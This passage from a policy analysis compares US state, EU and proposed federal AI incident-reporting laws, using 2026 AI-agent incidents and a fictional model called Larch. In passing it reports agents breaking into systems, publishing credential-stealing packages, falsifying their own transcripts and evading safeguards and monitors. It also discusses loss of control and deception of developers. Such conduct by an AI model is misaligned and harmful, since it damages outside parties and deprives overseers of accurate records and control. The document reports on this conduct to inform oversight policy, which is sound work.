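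Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported on September 9 that independent researchers had identified at least a dozen more websites where agents seemingly built by OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions. A researcher at the nonprofit CivAI told Reuters that he had counted 18 previously undisclosed sites that the agents used between May and July, and that there was almost certainly more to find. The two counts may overlap, and many of the visits may have been trivial, though this is difficult to judge from outside.

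A reporting deadline could have made a large difference in this case if the sources are right that OpenAI had known for weeks, but only under a rule broad enough to cover the episode. A duty to report only serious harm would probably not have covered the wiki.

### Did voluntary disclosure work?

Anthropic's July account is the best evidence that voluntary reporting worked. The two companies Anthropic reached did not know anything had happened, and it could have fixed its test environment and kept quiet. Instead, it published the account within a week of discovery and later published a harsher one of its own models. It also invited METR to investigate, with access to transcripts and to staff who were free to share confidential information. In October it disclosed episodes that few outsiders would have traced to it.

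OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach is weaker evidence. Hugging Face had already published its account and gone to law enforcement, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI deserves credit for acting quickly once it understood what had happened, but by then it could hardly have counted on silence to hide its role. It apparently did stay silent about the wiki, where it was under less pressure to disclose.

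Even the good examples left the important choices to the developer. Anthropic decided which October episodes to describe and in how much detail. Its reasons for withholding names from the public were sensible, but would not justify withholding them from a regulator with a duty of confidence. In September, Anthropic promised to adopt clear criteria for what it reports about its models' behaviour and when. That would make its conduct more predictable, though the company would still write the criteria and judge its own compliance.

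All the cases described here also come from two companies. Anthropic encouraged other labs to do similar reviews, but outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that has announced nothing had no incidents or did not look for them. A duty to report would not fully solve this, because a company can report only what it finds.

On balance, the companies disclosed incidents quickly once they had decided to, and the larger failing was what they left out or had not yet found. The 2026 cases therefore support requiring developers to report events they would rather not mention more than they support making existing reports a few days faster. Several jurisdictions had incident-reporting laws in force by then, but GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that agents had breached and the AI firms themselves.

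## What do state and European laws already require?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws requiring frontier developers to report certain incidents to a government body. The Californian and European laws were already in force when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, yet officials in California said that even the Hugging Face breach fell short of their state's threshold. This is mostly because, with one narrow exception, these laws set deadlines only for reporting harm that has already happened, and a worrying test result rarely involves any.

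California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a much broader bill in 2024, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use nearly the same definitions as SB 53. The law firm summary *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template.

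*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the states' most demanding proposals failed and that the more modest ones that passed matched what the industry already did. That may be why the laws have stricter requirements for publishing safety policies and system cards, which large developers already produced, than for reporting test findings to officials.

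The table lists each law's reporting duty. "Operations" are the individual calculations used to train a model. The Code is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign and follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
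| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition | Same definition | "Serious incident" |
| Clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
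| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt | Exempt | Officials have a duty of confidence |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
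| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety policies and audits from January 1, 2028 | Duties from August 2, 2025; Commission's power to fine from August 2, 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315 has no general starting date. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* reports that legislators adopted the bill on May 29, 2026, and the governor signed it on July 6. Under the state's default rule, a bill passed before June takes effect on the following January 1, which in this case is January 1, 2027.

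### Deadlines, follow-up and fines

The most visible difference between New York's law and California's is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, highlights the 72-hour deadline. When the clock starts could matter even more. California's SB 53 counts from "discovering" the incident, but does not specify whether that happens when a company's engineers see what happened or when its lawyers conclude that the event qualifies.

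Suppose a fictional model called Larch logs in to a hospital's server without being told to and changes the settings, injuring a patient. On May 10, engineers find records that tie the injury to Larch. Lawyers finish their analysis on June 7. Under Illinois's law, which has the clearest wording of the three, a report would be due by May 13 because the engineers had the necessary facts on May 10. In California, the company could argue that the deadline is June 22. New York's law lists both starting points, the engineers' discovery and the lawyers' conclusion, joined by "or", so the company might try to claim the later one and report on June 10.

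First reports under the state laws can contain very little. The developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require it to say whether internal use was involved. A developer that learns more afterwards "may" file an amended report, but has no duty to. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and a companion piece on California object that nothing in SB 53 lets Cal OES demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. Anthropic's later withdrawal of part of its first account of the July break-ins strengthens this objection, because under SB 53 a developer in that position could leave its first report uncorrected.

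The EU's Code is stricter here. Signatories send intermediate reports at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The fines are small relative to the size of the companies. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer it applies to. Under the EU's rule, a company with $10 billion in worldwide turnover would risk a fine of up to $300 million. All three state laws fine only large developers for failing to report. A start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million a year must also report critical safety incidents, but it can't be fined under them for failing to do so. That could matter because a young company can raise enough money to train a frontier model long before it has much revenue.

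Confidentiality is fairly strong in every case, but it also limits who can learn from a report. Cal OES and California's Attorney General may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law does not similarly allow the two offices to warn other developers exposed to the same failure. The public gets an anonymised annual summary. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, New York's a year later, and Illinois's in January 2029.

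### What counts as a "critical safety incident"?

SB 53 lists four kinds of event, and the other two states copy the list almost word for word. Two of the four events depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

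**Theft or tampering.** The first kind of event is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, "that results in death or bodily injury". The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If a foreign intelligence service stole Larch's weights tomorrow, the developer would not have to report the theft under this heading until it led to death or injury. By then the thieves would have had the model for weeks or months, and a warning would have lost most of its value.

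The same statute's whistleblower chapter has a wider version of this clause that also counts property damage or loss. That version helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not expand what the company must report.

**Catastrophic harm.** The next category is harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The Institute for Law & AI reads this as covering only harm that meets the definition's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It lists this among three categories that require physical harm. That is slightly too strong, because SB 53 includes intangible property, so destroying data worth more than $1 billion could qualify even if nobody was injured. A fall in a company's share price does not count. None of the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 came near either threshold.

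**Loss of control.** An incident also occurs when a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury. There is no minimum number of victims, so one injured patient would be enough in Larch's case. The Hugging Face breach was a very clear loss of control, but it would not meet this definition because nobody was physically hurt. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that roughly 1,200 agents were involved and 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

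The last kind of event, deception, requires no harm, so it is the only part of the definition that could cover a test finding. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Two further conditions narrow it considerably.

The deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If testers give Larch a secret task and a monitor to evade, California does not treat Larch's deception as an incident, however successful, because they designed the test to elicit it. Anthropic's test of whether a model could finish a hidden side task without detection looks like an evaluation of this kind. The exclusion does not apply if Larch deletes log entries to fool the monitor while repairing the company's code.

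A test designed to measure something other than deception falls between these two cases. "This behavior" most naturally means the deception itself, so the exclusion should not cover such a test. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that some of them successfully falsified their own transcripts. On a plain reading, the exclusion would not apply, because a hacking test is not designed to elicit false records.

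Yet the deception must also occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The Institute doubts that a developer can judge this with confidence. An agent that conceals its cheating on a test may be showing a dangerous general tendency, or may have found a shortcut that works only on that test. A developer that would prefer not to report can defend the second interpretation. The Institute also notes that SB 53 covers incidents involving models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that public data do not confirm whether the internal model mainly responsible in the Hugging Face case passed that threshold.

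One reasonable argument for excluding deliberate tests is that developers build them to provoke bad behaviour, often under conditions that would never occur in ordinary use. But the exclusion applies even when the results are severe. The better a developer's tests for deception are, the more likely it is to find deception in a setting the law doesn't cover.

The legislature seems to have wanted broader reporting than it enacted. In the opening findings of SB 53, it declared that timely incident reports would help the government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Yet none of the four events that the Act defines as critical safety incidents is the emergence of a capability. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered, but the Act doesn't require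 it to do the same for the definition of a critical safety incident.

### The summaries of internal-use risk

A separate duty under SB 53 comes closer to requiring developers to report test findings. A large developer must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to Cal OES in writing.

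This duty applies even if nothing has gone wrong and the model is not on sale. If Larch's developer tests whether the model could escape its controls while repairing company code, and writes up the risk, the developer should send the state a summary even if it never releases Larch. The RAISE Act and SB 315 impose almost the same duty.

It is still far from real-time reporting. If a developer sends a summary on April 1 and makes an alarming discovery on April 2, the next summary is due on July 1, 90 days after the discovery. California also lets the developer set a different timetable by announcing it. In New York the office must agree to a different timetable, and SB 315 also refers to agreement by the state agency. This gives officials some leverage over a company that proposes to report once a year.

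The developer must summarise "any" assessments it has made, but this clause does not say which tests to run or how thorough to be. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company can therefore limit what Cal OES learns by examining its internal risks less carefully. Large developers must also publish a safety policy that covers internal use, and can be fined for breaking it. This is only a partial check, because a company could be fined for skipping quarterly tests it had promised, but could avoid that risk by promising very little.

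A summary can also leave out the detail that an official would need. For example, "We assessed the risk of the model evading oversight and found it low" might satisfy a lenient reader, but an official could not use it to check the conclusion. SB 53 penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, but it does not require anyone to attach test scores.

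The public is unlikely to see these summaries. California exempts them from public-records requests, and the state's annual report covers only critical safety incidents, so outsiders may never learn how many summaries arrived or how long they were. The Institute for Law & AI adds that SB 53 does not authorise sharing them. New York's law expressly allows its office to pass them to other government bodies. But its public-records exemption refers to summaries under section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption despite the mistake, but the office should have it corrected.

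Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The auditors will examine compliance with the part of SB 315 that covers the safety policy, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and they can see unredacted material. Incident reporting is in a different part of the law, so they will examine it only where the company's safety policy makes promises about incidents.

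### The European duty

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Because the Act doesn't specify a number of days for reporting, the Code sets the deadlines.

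Under the Code, a signatory that becomes aware of its model's involvement in a serious incident has:

- 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
- 10 days to report a death;
- 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

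The deadline for reporting a death is probably longer than for a hack because it often takes longer to establish what part a model played in someone's death than to see that it broke into a server. The law firm guide *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* (act legal) stresses that the Code is voluntary and that its duties to track and report incidents apply throughout a model's life, including before it is in use.

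Whether any of these deadlines applies depends on the meaning of "serious incident", which is central to the Institute for Law & AI's argument. The AI Act was first drafted for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but they did not adapt the definition of a serious incident. It still refers to a malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many of these terms are vague or undefined. The Commission's further draft guidance did not help much with models because, as Latham & Watkins explain, it concerned high-risk systems and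 did not address the Article 55 duty.

The Institute then applies the definition to the Hugging Face breach. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights is on the public record. That leaves harm to property, which in the context of AI systems appears to mean physical objects, so stolen credentials and copied code would not count. American state law includes intangible property but sets a higher damage threshold of $1 billion.

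The Commission's guidelines offer a possible solution to this. They treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and give "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters and cyberattacks" as examples. Self-exfiltration means a model copying out its own weights, so the Institute infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code supports this reading, because it lists hacking by a model as a risk that signatories must manage. I see no obvious flaw in the inference, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

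How far the Act covers unreleased models is also uncertain. It essentially applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model that drove most of the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, also took part, and an incident counts if a model led to it "directly or indirectly". The Institute argues that this makes the whole event reportable, including what the unreleased model did. An incident that involved only unreleased models might not have to be reported.

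OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. It did not report an episode in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute suspects that legal uncertainty is at least part of the reason for these gaps. Three incidents are a small sample, but only one is known to have been reported, which hardly suggests that companies interpret the duty broadly.

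### Model reports to the AI Office

The Code's rules on model reports matter more for test findings. Before a signatory puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it writes a Safety and Security Model Report covering the model's evaluations, the remaining risks and the reasons for considering them acceptable. The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, or in some cases up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim version first. Signatories should also provide results for the model "fully elicited", meaning that testers have tried to bring out everything it can do.

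A model report resembles a system card written for a regulator, so the company has less reason to remove sensitive details. Its timing has the same weakness as a system card's, because its date depends on when the company releases the model.

The Code's rules on updates come closer to real-time reporting. If a signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety, it must revise the report and send the revision to the AI Office within five business days of completing it. A new test finding about a model already on sale could trigger this duty. The company still decides when the revision is complete, though the Code asks for it within a reasonable time. American state law has no equivalent, since it requires companies to publish test results again only for a new or substantially modified model.

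### One finding under four laws

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, biologists finish testing the AI model Larch and conclude that it could seriously help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Larch did what the testers asked, and nobody has been harmed. The developer earns $2 billion a year, trained Larch with more than 10²⁶ operations, has signed the EU Code and plans to release the model in America and Europe on June 1.

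In California, the result may well reveal a catastrophic risk, because the Act lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as an example. But it is not a critical safety incident, because nobody has stolen the weights, the risk has not led to harm, the developer has kept control and Larch has deceived no one. The 15-day and 24-hour reporting rules both require a critical safety incident, so neither applies.

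Cal OES might learn of the finding from a quarterly summary if the company's staff are already using Larch and the company has assessed the danger of that use. But the company could reasonably treat help with weapons as a danger that comes from customers' use, and leave it for the release documents. Those are due on June 1, 92 days after the finding, and must summarise the risk assessments and their results, though the company may redact details to protect public safety. If the company cancels the release, it does not have to produce these documents.

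A result like this could reach the government by two other routes. First, an employee responsible for managing such risks could report it to the Attorney General, with legal protection, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public. Second, the company might have promised in its published safety policy to tell the government about such results. It could be fined for breaking that promise, but SB 53 does not require the policy to include one.

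New York also would not require an incident report on March 1. Its 72-hour deadline is one-fifth as long as California's, but it applies only to events that qualify. Illinois would not require a report either. From 2028, an auditor there might come across the finding, but the auditor would be judging whether the developer followed the law and its own policy, and the annual audit could be many months away.

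Larch's test result is not a serious incident under the ordinary reading of the EU's definition, because Larch has not led to any of the listed harms. The Commission's addition for cybersecurity breaches does not apply to a biology test. The AI Office would therefore receive the result in the model report around June 1, probably in more detail than any American state would. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the reporting duty should extend to material increases in biological and other systemic risks, and that the Act, read in light of its purpose, could already cover them. If the AI Office and the courts agreed, which neither companies nor regulators can count on today, Larch's developer would have to report without undue delay.

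So none of the four laws clearly requires a report in March. Larch's developer could comply with all of them without telling officials in California, New York, Illinois or the EU about the finding for three months.

### What officials can still change

California's requirements could change fairly soon. Executive Order N-9-26 directs the state's Government Operations Agency, working with Cal OES, to recommend amendments, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control like the Hugging Face breach. That definition would cover escapes and break-ins that injure nobody, but not necessarily Larch's biology result, because Larch never escaped anyone's control. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed wider reporting triggers for the same review.

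The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026) is more favorable to the existing approach. It describes SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma, since rules made too early may entrench bad policy while delay leaves the public exposed. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, which government bodies help verify. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this a critical first step, and expect California's early decisions, such as how to triage information about incidents, to shape its management of AI risk for years.

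They also accept that California must ensure officials receive enough information about serious incidents. On this point, their position is closer to the Institute for Law & AI's than the tone of either suggests. Verification requires enough information to check, but Cal OES currently receives only short incident notices and summaries of whatever internal assessments a company has made, and it has no express power to order an investigation.

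New York may have the most room to act without new legislation. The RAISE Act authorises the new office to make rules and to "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The Act's examples include information after a critical safety incident, but the list is open-ended. The office could try to use this power to require prompt notice of severe test findings. A developer would probably object that the legislature deliberately chose a narrow trigger for reporting, and that the power to consider a requirement does not clearly include the power to impose it.

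## What has the US federal government tried or proposed?

For about a year, the federal government required AI developers to share safety test results under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence and collect information from it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Members of Congress have since proposed several reporting laws, but none has passed. In October 2026, the White House told AI companies that reporting incidents was mandatory, but it didn't name a penalty for companies that fail to report.

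### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposed rule

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", its term for powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, public health or safety. In practice this meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that California, New York and Illinois later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

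A company training such a model, or planning to, had to keep the government informed about its training activities, its ownership of the model's weights and its security measures. It also had to report how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour or find weaknesses.

Developers had to report these results even if nothing had gone wrong. Until NIST issued testing standards, they had to include any results on whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself. The biology result from Larch, the fictional model, fits this description well.

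In January 2024, the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report information, especially their safety test results. The order set no deadline for reporting individual findings, and little is publicly known about what the developers sent.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency best known for export controls, proposed that companies notify it every quarter of any training run above the threshold that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then send questions, including some about red-team results. Companies would have 30 days to answer these and seven days to answer any follow-up. The bureau expected all this to take the affected companies about 5,000 hours a year in total.

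Suppose Larch's training and its biology test both fell in the first quarter of the year, and the test result came on March 1. The company's notification would have been due on April 15. If the bureau had sent its questions that day, the answers would have been due on May 15, 75 days after the finding. This is not much faster than the quarterly summaries that California now requires. But the bureau could have requested the test results themselves and then asked about anything unclear, while California's emergency office has no express power to do either.

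Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Three days later, he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his own AI policy. The bureau never finalized its rule. Critics had argued that a law about industrial production for defence was a poor basis for regulating software, and no court settled the question before the scheme ended. The Act's fine for willfully refusing to provide information was at most $10,000, which is tiny for companies of this size, although a court could add up to a year in prison.

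The scheme's sudden end is a good argument for legislation, because a president can revoke a predecessor's order in a day, while repealing a reporting law would take an act of Congress.

### Four bills

The main federal proposals are four bills. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate in September 2025. The other three are House bills from the summer of 2026. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June. A month later, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with Moran as co-sponsor. On the same day, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a much broader bill with support from both parties.

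The table compares their texts as introduced.

| | Moran: AI Incident Reporting Act | Obernolte: FRONTIER Act | Lieu: AI Kill Switch Act | Hawley–Blumenthal: AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that Commerce designates, based on capability or other thresholds | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties for larger companies | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
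| Trigger | Dangerous capabilities, attempts to evade control, theft of weights, some near misses | "Critical safety incident" | "Covered incident" outside structured testing | A request from the Energy Department |
| Deadline | 7 days; faster if serious harm is imminent or under way | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days | None for incidents |
| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | Commerce's Under Secretary for AI Security; law enforcement for the 24-hour reports | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Energy |
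| Maximum penalty | $2 million per violation, per day | $1 million per violation, per day | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency-order provisions | No maximum; at least $1 million a day |
| Must the company promptly report Larch's biology result? | Yes, if the capability could pose serious risks | No | No | Only if asked |

The daily penalties make these bills much tougher than the state laws. A company that reported 30 days late could owe up to $60 million under Moran's bill and $30 million under Obernolte's, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

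### Moran's early-warning bill

Moran's bill is almost certainly the one whose sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm" measure. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, reports that he called it an early-warning mechanism. Moran's is also the only one of the four bills that would clearly require a developer to report a dangerous capability soon after finding it.

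A developer would have seven days to report after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. Such activity includes capabilities that could materially help someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or attack important software and infrastructure. A capability would be reportable even if nobody had used it, and whether or not testers had asked for it. If biologists finished testing Larch on March 1, the report on its biological abilities would be due by March 8. Its success against a replica of a power company's control system would probably be reportable too.

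The bill also covers evidence that a model can materially speed up AI research unprompted, if the developer knows or reasonably believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

The bill has an exception for misbehaviour during tests, such as deceiving evaluators or resisting shutdown, but it is considerably narrower than California's. It applies only if the behaviour arises solely from a test designed to elicit it, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in real use. The last condition prevents a developer from dismissing a bad result merely because testers provoked it, but the developer would still be the first to judge what the result indicates.

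Under this clause, a near miss counts if a serious event was reasonably likely and only luck, or something else unrelated to the company's safeguards, prevented it. If a safeguard worked as intended and prevented the event, it would therefore not count. This sensibly limits the number of reports, but it would leave out evidence about how often companies rely on their last safeguard.

The clause on misbehaviour has a different problem, because it has no threshold for severity. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 attempted to circumvent a safeguard in fewer than one in ten thousand outputs. At a rate close to that limit, a million outputs could contain nearly 100 attempts, most of them trivial, and the bill, read literally, could require a report on each. The Commerce Department could prevent this through its rules, which must minimise undue burden, but fixing the text would be better.

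Under the bill's seven-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report by July 4, a week before the Hugging Face break-in, if it had treated the June 27 alert as an attempt to gain unauthorised access. If it had started counting only on July 5, when it found that an internal service had been taken over, the report would have been due on July 12, a day after the break-in began. The bill would require faster reports of anything that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but staff who did not recognise the danger would not have used that deadline either.

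After receiving a report, the Secretary of Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours if the report presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days otherwise. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, the press release from Moran's office, describes the 48-hour category more broadly and includes evidence that a model can improve itself autonomously. Under the bill's text, such evidence would qualify only if it presented an imminent or ongoing risk. A result like Larch's might therefore take 37 days to reach Congress, seven for the developer to report it and 30 for the department to pass it on.

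Developers would get considerable protection in return. Reports would be exempt from public-records laws, and courts could not admit them as evidence against the company that filed them. Governments could use the information to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting law, but not otherwise to regulate or penalise the company. The company would remain liable for any harm that others could prove with independent evidence. The Secretary could demand records, issue subpoenas and require supplemental reports, so a company could not simply leave a misleading first report uncorrected.

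The bill's requirements would not start immediately, because the department would have 180 days after enactment to decide which models and developers the law covers. If the bill had become law the day Moran introduced it, that deadline would have fallen in late December 2026.

### Obernolte's broader bill

The reporting rules in the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act) closely resemble those in the state laws. The bill has the same 72-hour deadline as New York and Illinois and covers the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Unlike the state laws, it would count theft of a model's weights and loss of control even if nobody died or was injured.

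This change would very likely have made the Hugging Face breach reportable, although the bill does not define "loss of control". It would not speed up the reporting of Larch's biology result, which would still not count as a critical safety incident.

The government might learn of the result in other ways. Large developers would send the Commerce Department summaries of internal-use risk every three months, as under the state laws. The largest companies would also have to hire federally licensed independent verification organisations. With access to staff and unredacted records, these organisations would assess whether the company adequately controls catastrophic risk, and report to the company and the government at the same time. They would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. An assessor who saw Larch's result in March could alert officials long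 before the model's release in June, but would have no duty to do so within days.

A company counts among the largest if it had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending during the previous 36 months. Much smaller developers must also report incidents and can be fined, which closes the gap in the state laws that spares smaller start-ups from fines.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a discussion draft of a wider bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, the new version kept the core safety provisions and dropped sections on topics such as the workforce. It also narrowed the draft's blanket preemption (federal law overriding state law) to three specific functions. Moran preferred to separate incident reporting from these larger questions.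 PYMNTS reports that he believed a standalone bill could attract support from both parties and move faster.

### Lieu's and Hawley's bills

Lieu mainly wants to ensure that companies can shut down a dangerous system and that the government can order them to. To support that aim, companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct.

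All these events must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This bill would therefore not require anyone to report the Larch results, whatever they revealed. Moran supports both bills, even though only one covers dangerous capabilities found in tests. The two could work together, with Moran's bill giving officials a warning and Lieu's giving them the power to act on a real-world incident.

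Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that Lieu cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason for the bill. Yet the breach started during a hacking test, so OpenAI could try to argue that the exclusion applied. That argument is weak for the part of the breach that took place on Hugging Face's systems, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", which leaves a company's lawyers room to argue that the exclusion covers such a case.

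The coverage rule applies only to a company that operates a qualifying system, offers "such technology" to third parties and earns at least $500 million a year from it. If a court applied these conditions to each system separately, the law would not cover a model that the company used only internally. The Secretary could update the definition by rule.

The Senate bill would instead require the Energy Department to set up a programme within 90 days to test advanced systems for risks such as loss of control, scheming and weaponisation. Developers would have to participate and provide materials on request, potentially including code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release a covered system without complying.

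This would give officials much deeper access than an incident report, but they would have to know what to ask for. The bill sets no deadline for telling anyone about an unexpected result, so a developer that discovered Larch's abilities on March 1 could wait for a request. The bill defines an "adverse AI incident" broadly enough to include an attempt at scheming, but it uses the term to describe what the programme should test for and does not require developers to report such incidents themselves.

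*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supports the bill but criticises it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. The duty to answer requests could arguably apply during development, because the bill's definition of a developer includes a company taking steps to start a training run. However, the bill's automatic checkpoint comes when a system is released outside the company.

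### Where the bills stand

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* lists Moran's bill, H.R. 9477, as "Introduced". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

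Interest in September was greater than this record suggests. After current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risks from their own products, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. In their letter, they cited the recent AI break-ins and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, also reported renewed campaigning for Lieu's and Obernolte's bills. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess lasting until after the November election. He said Congress should not "smother American innovation" with overly burdensome rules.

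Most legislation also needs 60 votes in the Senate. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### The accord and the October statement

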